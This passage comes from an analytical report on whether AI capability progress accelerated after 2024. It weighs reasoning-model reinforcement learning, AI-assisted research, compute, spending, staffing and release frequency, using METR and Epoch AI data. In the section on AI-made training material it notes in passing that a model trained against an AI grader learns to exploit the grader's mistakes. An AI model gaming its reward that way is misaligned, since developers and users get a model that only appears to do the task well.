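The task lengths are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and it estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that, as models solve more of the tasks, the results depend more on how researchers analyse them. Correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and changed earlier models' horizons less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which hardly matters over several years. But if horizons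 double every four months, it equals more than a month of progress, a serious error for anyone looking for a change within the past half year.

METR published a replacement on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models on skills that matter for AI research and concluded that these skills were improving rapidly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

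The new tasks address the ceiling but make 2026 harder to compare with earlier years. If METR changes the tasks at the same time as the pace may be changing, a bend in the trend could come from either change. The weak results on judgement also matter for whether AI is speeding up research, because progress is hardest to check in choosing what to study. A trend based on tasks with clear answers may overstate how quickly models are becoming able to do the whole job of research.

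### Are the models bending, or the ruler?

Capability has no natural unit. A clearly higher ECI score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but a claim that the pace of progress has doubled compares the sizes of the gaps between models, and those sizes depend on the S-curve that ECI assumes. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts for as much as a rise from 73% to 88%. A different curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. Time horizons do have a unit, but as we saw earlier with the Claude models, whether their growth is speeding up can depend on whether we count minutes or doublings.

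A smooth change of scale can turn a straight trend into a curve, but it can't put a sharp corner in it. A sudden change of pace in 2024 would therefore show up on any smooth scale. However, it is hard to tell a corner from a gentle curve with only a couple of dozen noisy scores, and some of Epoch AI's gentle curves also forecast well.

A more specific worry is that benchmarks change along with the models. People write new ones when the old ones no longer distinguish the best models from one another, and many newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, which developers were also training their models to do. Adding them to the index weights it towards the strengths of the newest models. The slope term is meant to correct for benchmarks that separate models more sharply, but it works fully only if every benchmark follows the same S-curve. Otherwise, the index could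 show an acceleration even if models improved steadily.

METR's tasks might produce a similar bend. METR combines a collection of very short software tasks with a collection of longer ones and fits one curve to both. If the longer tasks separate strong agents from weak ones more sharply, an agent that improves steadily will seem to speed up as it moves from the short tasks to the longer ones. Models with horizons of a few minutes, such as GPT-4, were near the boundary between the two collections just before both series bent upwards. The two measures may therefore share an artefact, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. But this explanation would also have to account for why progress nearly stopped in both series for a year after GPT-4.

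WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark, and its trend shows no bend. We would expect this if the bend in combined measures came from stitching tests together, but also if developers had improved their models mainly on work that computers can check, using training that did not help much under WeirdML's restrictions. A fixed set of tasks outside mathematics and programming could distinguish these explanations if it were hard enough to separate models from 2022 through 2026. Epoch AI names the shortage of benchmarks that span enough models as the main limitation of its study.

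## Do reasoning models explain the faster progress since 2024?

Reasoning models probably explain most of the faster progress in late 2024 and 2025, and AI assistance probably explains very little of it. The answer for 2026 is less clear, partly because AI now does some of the work of training reasoning models.

### How a reasoning model learns

After pretraining, a language model can continue almost any text, but it does not solve hard problems reliably. To turn it into a reasoning model, developers collect problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with a known answer or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out its working before it answers. A checker gives each attempt a reward, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In a simple version of the method, the training procedure then adjusts the network like this:

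size of the push towards an attempt = reward − average reward

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. The procedure then makes each successful attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each failed attempt less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that it solves only some of the time. Attempts that split a problem into steps, or check a result and start again, succeed more often, so the model learns to do these things more often without needing to be shown how to reason.

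Reinforcement learning teaches a model little for the computation it uses. Pretraining corrects the model at every word, while reinforcement learning may only tell it whether an attempt thousands of words long was right or wrong. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining from the same computation.

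Even so, it gave developers two new ways to use more computation. They could do more reinforcement learning, and they could let the finished model think longer about each question, which researchers call inference scaling. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published charts of the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition against each kind of computation. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line on both. But the horizontal axes are logarithmic, as Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computation again.

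### The case that this caused the 2024 break

Adding reasoning to a model often raised its score by as much as a year of ordinary progress. The table uses Epoch AI's ECI scores for models that four developers released shortly before and after adding reasoning.

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, August 2024: 129.1 | o1-preview, September 2024: 135.8 | 6.7 |
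| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024: 133.1 | R1, January 2025: 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024: 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025: 141.8 | 7.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024: 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025: 136.2 | 1.0 |

The DeepSeek pair is the cleanest comparison because R1 and V3 were built from the same pretrained network. The other pairs may differ in more than reasoning. Google's small gain shows that reasoning training did not work equally well for every company at first.

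Increasing pretraining helped much less. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4, and OpenAI soon quietly retired it. GPT-4.5 scored five points below o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier.

AI assistance would have had to be implausibly strong in 2024 to produce a break of that size. By Greenblatt's figures, the 1.85-fold speedup Epoch AI measured on the ECI would require a labour uplift of about 4.5. His guess for Anthropic in April 2026, after a year of coding agents, was only 1.55. The methods behind o1 must also have been developed before its release, so any AI help with them came from models at about the level of GPT-4.

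The dates fit reasoning models less neatly than this suggests. METR's time horizon began growing faster just after reasoning models arrived, but the ECI sped up some months before, so they cannot explain the start of the ECI's acceleration. Developers may have been using more reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before they let models think at length, but they have published too little to confirm it. Either way, the earlier start makes AI assistance a worse explanation, because the AI tools available then were weaker.

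The concentration of gains in mathematics and programming also points to reinforcement learning. This concentration is partly deliberate. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes companies paying thousands to millions of dollars for new training data that closely resembles popular benchmarks. They do not train on the test questions themselves, but scores rise fastest on whatever they target. Lambert also thinks that current reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to use longer thinking in subjects already covered in pretraining.

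### Ord's argument that the gains must slow

Ord accepts that reasoning models brought large gains but argues that developers cannot repeat them cheaply, partly because most of the initial improvement came from longer thinking. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the amount of text it wrote while thinking and measured how far below that line Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell. Assuming that Anthropic built the newer model from the older one, this gap is what reinforcement learning added for the same amount of writing. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap was 6 percentage points, while thinking up to 30 times as long added another 28. Longer thinking therefore supplied 82% of the gain on those problems, 63% on a test of difficult science questions and 92% on a mock mathematics competition.

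Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier credited about half the gain to reinforcement learning and half to longer thinking, based on the reasoning model's score with its thinking turned off. Ord replied that even then the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor. His correction is sound, but the split is partly arbitrary because, as he acknowledges, the model needed the reinforcement learning to make good use of 30 times the text.

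The split between the two kinds of computation matters because a company pays for training once, but pays for longer thinking every time someone asks a question.

Reinforcement learning also scales poorly, on Ord's reading of the o1 charts. Using 100 times as much thinking raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart for o3, on a similar test, showed accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord estimates that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times the pretraining, would require a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

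That bad bargain was cheap while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. The table follows Ord's arithmetic, taking pretraining as 1.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |

Ord uses the first two rows as plausible figures for o1 and o3. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model had reached the third row. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump beyond GPT-5. He thought scaling would no longer be cheap after that.

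Ord found signs of the same problem in METR's time horizons. METR gives each model enough computation for its performance to level off, whatever that costs, so a rising horizon may partly reflect rising spending. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord calculated an hourly cost for each agent by dividing the cost of a task by the hours a person would need for it. At their most economical task lengths, the agents cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities. On tasks of an hour and a half, o3 cost about $350 an hour, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Across the models METR had charted, longer horizons tended to go with higher hourly costs, which Ord called moderate evidence that unsustainable spending was driving part of the trend.

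### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that computation per task can rise because the tasks are larger or because agents use more computation for the same amount of work. Suppose, with invented prices, that an agent does one-hour tasks for $12 each and its successor does four-hour tasks for $48. Computation per task has quadrupled, but if a person costs $120 an hour, both agents cost a tenth as much as human work. Improvements of that kind could continue indefinitely without making agents more expensive than people. If the successor instead cost $480 for a four-hour task, it would be as expensive as a person, and further improvements of that kind would not be worth buying.

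Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the cheaper sort, with exceptions such as the gold-medal-level results on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on using much more computation relative to human cost. He offered no measurements, and his charts used made-up data to illustrate the distinction.

Ord's own figures partly support Greenblatt. GPT-5 came out four months after o3, and on two-hour tasks it cost about $120 an hour, about a third of o3's hourly cost on shorter tasks. Ord worries that METR's prices for OpenAI models were several times too high, but this affects the comparison less because both models are OpenAI's. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, near the limit of their abilities, where small differences in performance change the cost a lot. Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date, which would settle the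 disagreement.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the idea that high costs last. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens (pieces of text) with o4-mini in April 2025 and only 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the same capability generally falls very roughly five to ten times each year. This figure may overstate progress, because smaller models that learn from larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere.

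Its reply also questions the 10,000-fold figure. Ord had to read slopes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers, and small differences in those readings change the estimate a great deal. If the rise from 33% to 66% is exact, going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,000 times the computation. More importantly, better training algorithms and better problems change the slope. One published comparison found more than twice the slope with a better algorithm, though with far less computation than OpenAI used. OpenAI also had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was such a small part of its training costs.

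### What each view implied for 2026

In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord expected the gains from reinforcement learning to run out and the cost of longer thinking to limit its use. Developers would then return to pretraining for some of their gains, and the future would look like a mix of 2025 and the years 2022 to 2024. He gave no rate, but an even mix of Epoch AI's 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models would be 10 points a year.

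GPT-5.2 Pro is a fair starting point because it was almost exactly on the reasoning trend in December 2025. At 10 points a year from there, the record would have reached about 160 by 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that day, a rate of 15 points a year. But its 90% interval runs from 159 to 166, so this one score doesn't rule out a moderate slowdown. By 1 September, the time without a new record since Fable 5 was still shorter than the gap between o1 and the next record in early 2025.

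Greenblatt's reply made no forecast. It implies only that inference costs need not have slowed progress in 2026, as Ord expected they would. Greenblatt's separate prediction of a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speedup from AI would turn 14 points a year into roughly 16 to 18. Over the six months from GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5, the difference between 14 and 16 points a year amounts to one point, well within the error. The public record is therefore some evidence against Ord's slowdown, but little evidence on whether Greenblatt had the size of the AI effect right. Lambert, who in 2025 expected no obvious acceleration, would have found little in public scores to change his mind.

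The steady pace casts doubt on the idea that developers sped up progress just by adding computation to reinforcement learning. Ord thinks o3 used about ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning as o1. The ECI rose 4.4 points between them, and some of that gain must have come from other improvements. At that rate, gaining 14 points a year would take more than three tenfold increases every year. No company could afford such increases once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining. Much of the progress in 2026 must therefore have come from other sources, such as better training problems, better algorithms, larger pretraining runs or help from AI.

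METR measured the 1.9-fold speedup in the progress of Anthropic's internal models against a period that already includes the arrival of reasoning models, so their arrival cannot explain it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause either. But a company can move computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning while the total grows as before. If Anthropic did this later than OpenAI, it might still have been in the stage where scaling takes little compute in 2026, after its rivals had passed it. METR saw the company's training and compute data, but outsiders cannot check this possibility from the public version of its report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may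 overstate the improvement. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks.

### When AI makes the training material

The two explanations are compatible, because AI can speed up progress by improving reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks much of the progress in reinforcement learning since o3 probably came from better and more varied problems, which models can write. A programming problem needs starting files, instructions and tests that accept every correct solution and reject the wrong ones. A model can draft all of these and then attempt the problem repeatedly, so that staff can discard problems that are too easy or too hard for a model to learn from.

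Models can also grade answers that no program can check. To train a model to write a legal summary, for example, a developer can have another model score each attempt against a list of criteria. This extends reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code, but the new model learns to exploit any mistakes the grader makes. Lambert was sceptical in 2025, judging language models not much better than people at choosing between answers.

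Finally, models generate training data for their successors. A developer can have a strong model reason at length about hard problems, keep the attempts that pass checks, and train the next model on them. The next model may then reach the same answers with much less reasoning. This weakens Ord's claim that gains from longer reasoning require extra compute at every use, because the developer can spend the compute once and build part of the gain into the next model.

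The overlap makes it easy to count the same progress twice. Suppose reinforcement learning adds 8 points a year to a company's models, but would add only 5 on the same budget if people had to write all the problems. Someone who sorts progress by method credits reinforcement learning with 8 points, and someone who asks what AI contributed credits AI with 3. Both are right, but the 3 points are part of the 8, so the two figures shouldn't be added together.

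A company could hire more people to write training problems, so AI help with that job works like extra staff. But no company could hire enough people to write out millions of long solutions. Estimates of labour uplift leave out uses of AI that hiring couldn't replace, so an uplift of 1.6 could understate how much AI contributes to progress, even if researchers reported it perfectly.

### Evidence that could separate them

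A developer could measure part of the overlap directly by training two copies of a small model with the same amount of computation, one on problems that people wrote and one on problems that AI wrote, and comparing them on tests that neither was trained on. A third copy, trained on as many problems as people could write for the cost of the AI-written set, would show what AI adds by making problems cheaper. The results might not carry over to frontier models, but they would replace guesses about the most disputed quantity with measurements.

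Outsiders could run each new model at a fixed cost per hour of equivalent human work and see how quickly the time horizon grows from one model to the next. If it grew much more slowly than in METR's headline figures, Ord would be right that spending drives a good part of the trend. If it grew almost as fast, the improvement would have to come from better models, but that result would not show whether people or AI had made them better.

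Comparing companies helps only a little. DeepSeek released its first reasoning model four months after OpenAI, so it had the method early. Its best score rose by about 10 points a year from January 2025 to August 2026, while Anthropic's rose by about 16 a year from February 2025 to June 2026. Knowing how to train reasoning models was evidently not enough to keep up with Anthropic. But DeepSeek had both far fewer chips and weaker internal models to help its staff, and either could explain the difference.

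## Can growth in compute, spending and staff explain it?

Growth in compute, spending and staff explains much of why AI models have improved so quickly, but probably not why the pace picked up. No public data shows any of these inputs speeding up enough before 2024 or before late 2025 to account for the faster progress that began at each point. Anthropic's spending on compute did speed up sharply in 2026. That was too late to explain the start of the company's faster progress, but it will make it harder to tell what caused any gains in its next models.

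### What growth accounting predicts

Economists use growth accounting to divide a country's growth among causes such as more workers, more machines and better methods. We can do the same for AI models. The ECI rises with the number of times each input doubles, so a company that quadruples its compute every year adds two doublings a year, whether it starts with a thousand chips or a million. Its scores should follow a straight line even as its spending becomes very large. For scores to accelerate, some input has to start growing by a larger factor each year.

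The table applies the research model described earlier, assuming that staff and experiment compute matter equally and that ideas keep getting harder to find at the historical rate. Under these assumptions, each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, and each doubling of experiment compute or research staff eventually adds half that. The growth rates are hypothetical, though those in the first row are close to what leading companies have achieved.

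| Invented case | Training compute, yearly growth | Experiment compute, yearly growth | Research staff, yearly growth | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 4 times | 4 times | 2 times | 16 |
| Hiring speeds up | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times | 18 |
| Experiments speed up | 4 times | 8 times | 2 times | 18 |
| Training runs speed up | 8 times | 4 times | 2 times | 20 |
| Everything grows at twice the old rate | 16 times | 16 times | 4 times | 32 |

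To double the pace through inputs alone, a company would have to multiply its compute by 16 every year. Extra experiments and staff would also take about a year to make much difference, because faster growth in research effort has to accumulate first.

In the table, each doubling of an input gives the same amount of progress. A new method such as reasoning training can change that amount, so a trend's slope can change even if every input keeps growing at the same rate.

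### Training compute

OpenAI has usually used about 100 times as much training compute for each full generation of GPT, according to Epoch AI. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, that was growth of about fivefold a year. GPT-4.5 came out 23 months after GPT-4 and used ten times the pretraining compute, or growth of a little over threefold a year. Compute for the largest training runs was therefore growing more slowly, if anything, when the ECI began to rise faster.

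GPT-5 broke the pattern. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scored about 13 ECI points higher, so training compute can't explain that gain. OpenAI probably used less because reinforcement learning still took little compute, and adding it to a smaller network could improve the model more than pretraining another enormous one. A smaller network is also cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of users. Epoch AI expected the decline in training compute to be temporary, because OpenAI's supply of compute had grown much faster than its training runs.

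There are only guesses about training compute in 2026. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Mythos Preview took about 10^27 arithmetic operations to train. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, so training compute would have grown about 3.5-fold a year since GPT-4.

### Research compute

AI developers use most of their research compute for work other than the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and other work. At MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts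 when they went public, final runs accounted for about 23% and 12% of R&D compute spending.

Final training runs use a small share of a company's compute, so the company can enlarge them without spending more overall. If that share rose from 10% to 20%, compute for final runs would double, while everything else would lose only a ninth of its compute. By the table's arithmetic, the company's models would make a one-time gain of about four points. Nobody outside the companies knows how this split has changed from year to year, so such a shift could have contributed in 2024 or in late 2025.

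Total compute is easier to estimate. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its capacity over time. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. By that measure, OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025. The difference is small enough that it could come from the conversion and rounding.

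For the other companies, even the amount of compute is uncertain. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 1.7 million. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, with a wider interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. With intervals this wide, we can't detect changes in growth rate of the size that would matter here.

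OpenAI's research compute probably grew more slowly than its total compute. It has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the 2025 compute went to research and development, which would be about $8 billion. OpenAI spent $4 billion or $5 billion on research compute in 2024, depending on how one reads the press reports. Its research spending therefore about doubled while its total capacity more than quadrupled, and the rest of the new chips went to serving customers.

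### Spending at Anthropic

Anthropic has the best public record of spending because it filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Epoch AI's Josh You. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

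An average over three years could hide a change of pace. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives half-year totals and the revenue Anthropic earned per dollar of compute in two of the quarters. These figures and Anthropic's quarterly revenue are enough to work out most of the recent series.

| Quarter | Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure |
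|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.9 billion |
| April to June 2025 | $1.4 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $3.4 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $5.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | nearly $10 billion |

The fourfold rise between the two second quarters matches the 300% increase reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Spending grew a little over threefold a year from spring 2025 to early 2026, slightly below its long-run rate, and then tripled in six months, a rate of almost ninefold a year. METR's faster period for Anthropic starts in October 2025, well before that surge.

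Research got a growing share of the money. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $1.2 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026, about five times as much. If this spending had previously grown fourfold a year, like the total, its growth would have risen from fourfold to fivefold. Using the table's method, the same change in both training compute and experiment compute would raise the pace from about 16 points a year to 18. That would explain only a small part of the 90% speedup METR estimated.

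Spending is also an unreliable measure of computation. According to Todd, the price of compute used to fall by about 30% a year, so threefold growth in spending bought more than fourfold growth in computation. That fits OpenAI's figures well. But in early 2026 the price rose by 30% in four months. If Anthropic paid the new prices, part of its surge in spending went to higher prices instead of more computation. It may have avoided much of the increase, since it contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

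### Staff

Anthropic's workforce grew nearly fivefold in 2024, and its growth then slowed to about 2.7-fold a year through September 2026. Fortune reported that the company had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 and about 2,300 roughly two years later. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) gives prospectus figures of about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 at the end of September 2026. The fast hiring in 2024 coincided with the ECI's bend, but most of the record scores of late 2024 and 2025 came from OpenAI.

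These figures count all staff, and Anthropic was hiring many salespeople and support engineers as well as researchers, so the number of researchers could have grown faster or slower than the total. OpenAI's total staff grew about 2.3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, but we can't tell from that average whether growth sped up or slowed down.

Google DeepMind has no usable headcount series. Google created it in 2023 by merging two research groups and later moved other teams into it, so its headcount could jump without Google hiring anyone. Alphabet, the parent company, reports staff numbers only for the company as a whole.

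### Was Mythos Preview just a much larger model?

Training compute may have mattered much more for Mythos Preview than for the trend as a whole. Forecasting AI Futures estimates that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's own index. The most common explanation that doesn't involve AI assistance is that Anthropic trained a much bigger network.

The evidence for this is the model's fivefold price, a leak that placed it in a new tier above the Opus models, and Greenblatt's view that more or better pretraining caused much of the jump. If the network was five times larger and Anthropic trained it on the same amount of text, training took about five times the compute, or 2.3 more doublings. At 4.5 points per doubling, that adds about 10 points, which is more than enough.

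But GPT-4.5's results suggest a smaller gain. A tenfold increase in pretraining compute, together with nearly two years of better methods, brought only 11.5 points. At that rate, a fivefold increase would add at most 8 points, and probably fewer, since some of the 11.5 points came from better methods.

A high price is also weak evidence that a model is large. In 2026, Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, and it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. It may have charged more for its best model because customers would pay.

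Greenblatt's guess allows another check. The method that Denain and Wu use to price training runs is:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

With their figures of about 10^15 operations a second for a chip's speed, a quarter of that speed achieved in practice, and $2 an hour for its price, a training run of 10^27 operations costs about $2.2 billion. The extremes of their ranges give costs from $1.2 billion to $5.6 billion. Anthropic's total compute spending for 2025 was around $7 billion, if it grew smoothly between the quarters in the table. A run of that size would have taken about a third of the year's spending, whereas OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 took a tenth of its research compute alone.

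Forecasting AI Futures objects that 10^27 operations is about what Epoch AI's long-run trend predicts for a frontier model. The calculation above suggests this may be compatible with the larger-model explanation, since a run of ordinary size for the industry can still be exceptionally large for Anthropic. But the estimate depends on a guess and on Nvidia chip prices, and Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's chips.

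After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said AI had not helped significantly. This is evidence against AI as the cause, but a larger training run could still explain the gains, because the research may have made a larger run worthwhile. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the earlier trend. We would expect this if Mythos Preview led because of its size, but Mythos Preview may also have arrived too late to help build Opus 4.7.

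For training compute to keep progress faster for a year, each new run would have to exceed the last in compute by a larger margin than usual. Anthropic's spending before spring 2026 makes that unlikely, which fits METR's view that faster compute growth did not cause the speedup.

### Why outsiders can't separate the causes

Some of the data needed to answer this question is missing. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and doesn't disclose how much goes to training, research and customers. Epoch AI had to combine press reports of OpenAI's total expenses with its own estimates of what each released model cost to train.

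Even with better disclosure, it would be hard to separate the effect of AI use from the effects of compute, spending and staff, because they all rose together. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions in September. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and its quarterly compute bill grew about tenfold from the start of 2025. With so few data points, a statistical fit could attribute the faster progress to almost any of these factors.

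The accounts also don't separate growth in compute from AI assistance. Anthropic's research and development compute includes the chips that run Claude for its own staff, so treating the fivefold rise in that item as ordinary growth in compute misses some of the AI assistance.

Spending also takes time to affect models. Denain and Wu match each period's spending to the models released a quarter later, and contracts for capacity come a year or more before that. A speedup that began in October 2025 could therefore reflect decisions made in 2024, and the surge in Anthropic's spending during 2026 should appear mainly in models from late 2026 and 2027. If those models improve faster still, more compute will be as good an explanation as more help from AI.

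Finally, revenue from AI helps pay for the inputs. Todd calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic's 2023 revenue was only $41 million, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), or less than a tenth of its compute bill. Its revenue was half the compute bill in the first half of 2025 and nearly twice the bill a year later. Investors paid for most of the earlier growth, so sales can't have financed the 2024 speedup directly, though the prospect of sales attracted the investment.

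The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to reinvest revenue in research, talent and computing infrastructure. Suppose AI tools help its researchers build a better model, the model sells well, and Anthropic spends the proceeds on chips. Growth accounting would credit the next model's gains to compute, even though some of them resulted from AI's help with the earlier model. Correcting for this would require estimating how much less Anthropic would have earned with a worse model.

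The inputs may not keep growing at this rate. Frontier developers use a minority of the world's AI compute, so they can expand for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI argues that for scaling to continue, the whole industry would have to build compute faster, and its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If models kept improving at the same pace without this faster buildout, that would be stronger evidence that AI is helping than anything in the figures so far.

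## Are new models being released faster?

Companies have released models more often since 2023, but most of the additional releases are small updates, and new generations still arrive about once a year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Claude Opus 4.5 and announced Mythos Preview two months after that. Todd said this felt like an acceleration, but release dates alone aren't enough to tell whether it was.

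### Generations and updates

The table counts only releases that started a new generation, meaning the model's name had a new whole number. OpenAI's o1 and o3 count as generations. The gain is the difference from the first model of the previous generation. The last column counts later models in the same generation that beat every earlier model from that company on the ECI. Most scores come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's score comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

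| Company | First model of the generation | Release | Months since the last generation | ECI | Gain | Later company records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | | 126.2 | | 3 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, with o1-preview | September 2024 | 18 | 136.6 | 10.4 | 1 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 7 | 147.1 | 10.5 | 1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 4 | 150.0 | 2.9 | 5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 13 | 166 | 16 | at least 1 |
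| Anthropic | Claude 2 | July 2023 | | 119.5 | | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 8 | 126.5 | 7.0 | 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 | 143.0 | 16.5 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 13 | 162.5 | 19.5 | at least 2 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | December 2023 | | 116.9 | | 2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | 12 | 135.2 | 18.3 | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 11 | 153.1 | 17.9 | at least 2 |
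| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 11 | | | |

No company's model generations have come steadily closer together. Google's have been 11 or 12 months apart throughout. OpenAI's gap shrank to four months in 2025, when it merged its o series into GPT-5, then rose back to 13 months.

Updates within a generation became more frequent, but the time between generations hardly changed. Anthropic took 15 months to get from Claude 3 to Claude 4, setting a new company record about every 16 weeks. It took 13 months to get from Claude 4 to Claude 5, setting a new record about every eight weeks.

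The next table counts releases by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same Epoch AI data under three rules.

| Counting rule | 2024 | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New generations | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Releases that set a company record | 11 | 14 | 9 |
| Every model with an ECI score, including small ones | 25 | 37 | 25 |
| *Average ECI gain per company record* | *4.4* | *3.3* | *2.6* |

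The last column covers only eight months, so its 9 records correspond to about 13 or 14 a year, and its 25 models to about 37. Releases became more frequent between 2024 and 2025 and then levelled off, even though AI was writing far more of the companies' code in 2026. However, Anthropic and OpenAI both set new company records in the first three days of September, just after the cut-off, and including them would raise the yearly rate from about 13 to about 16.

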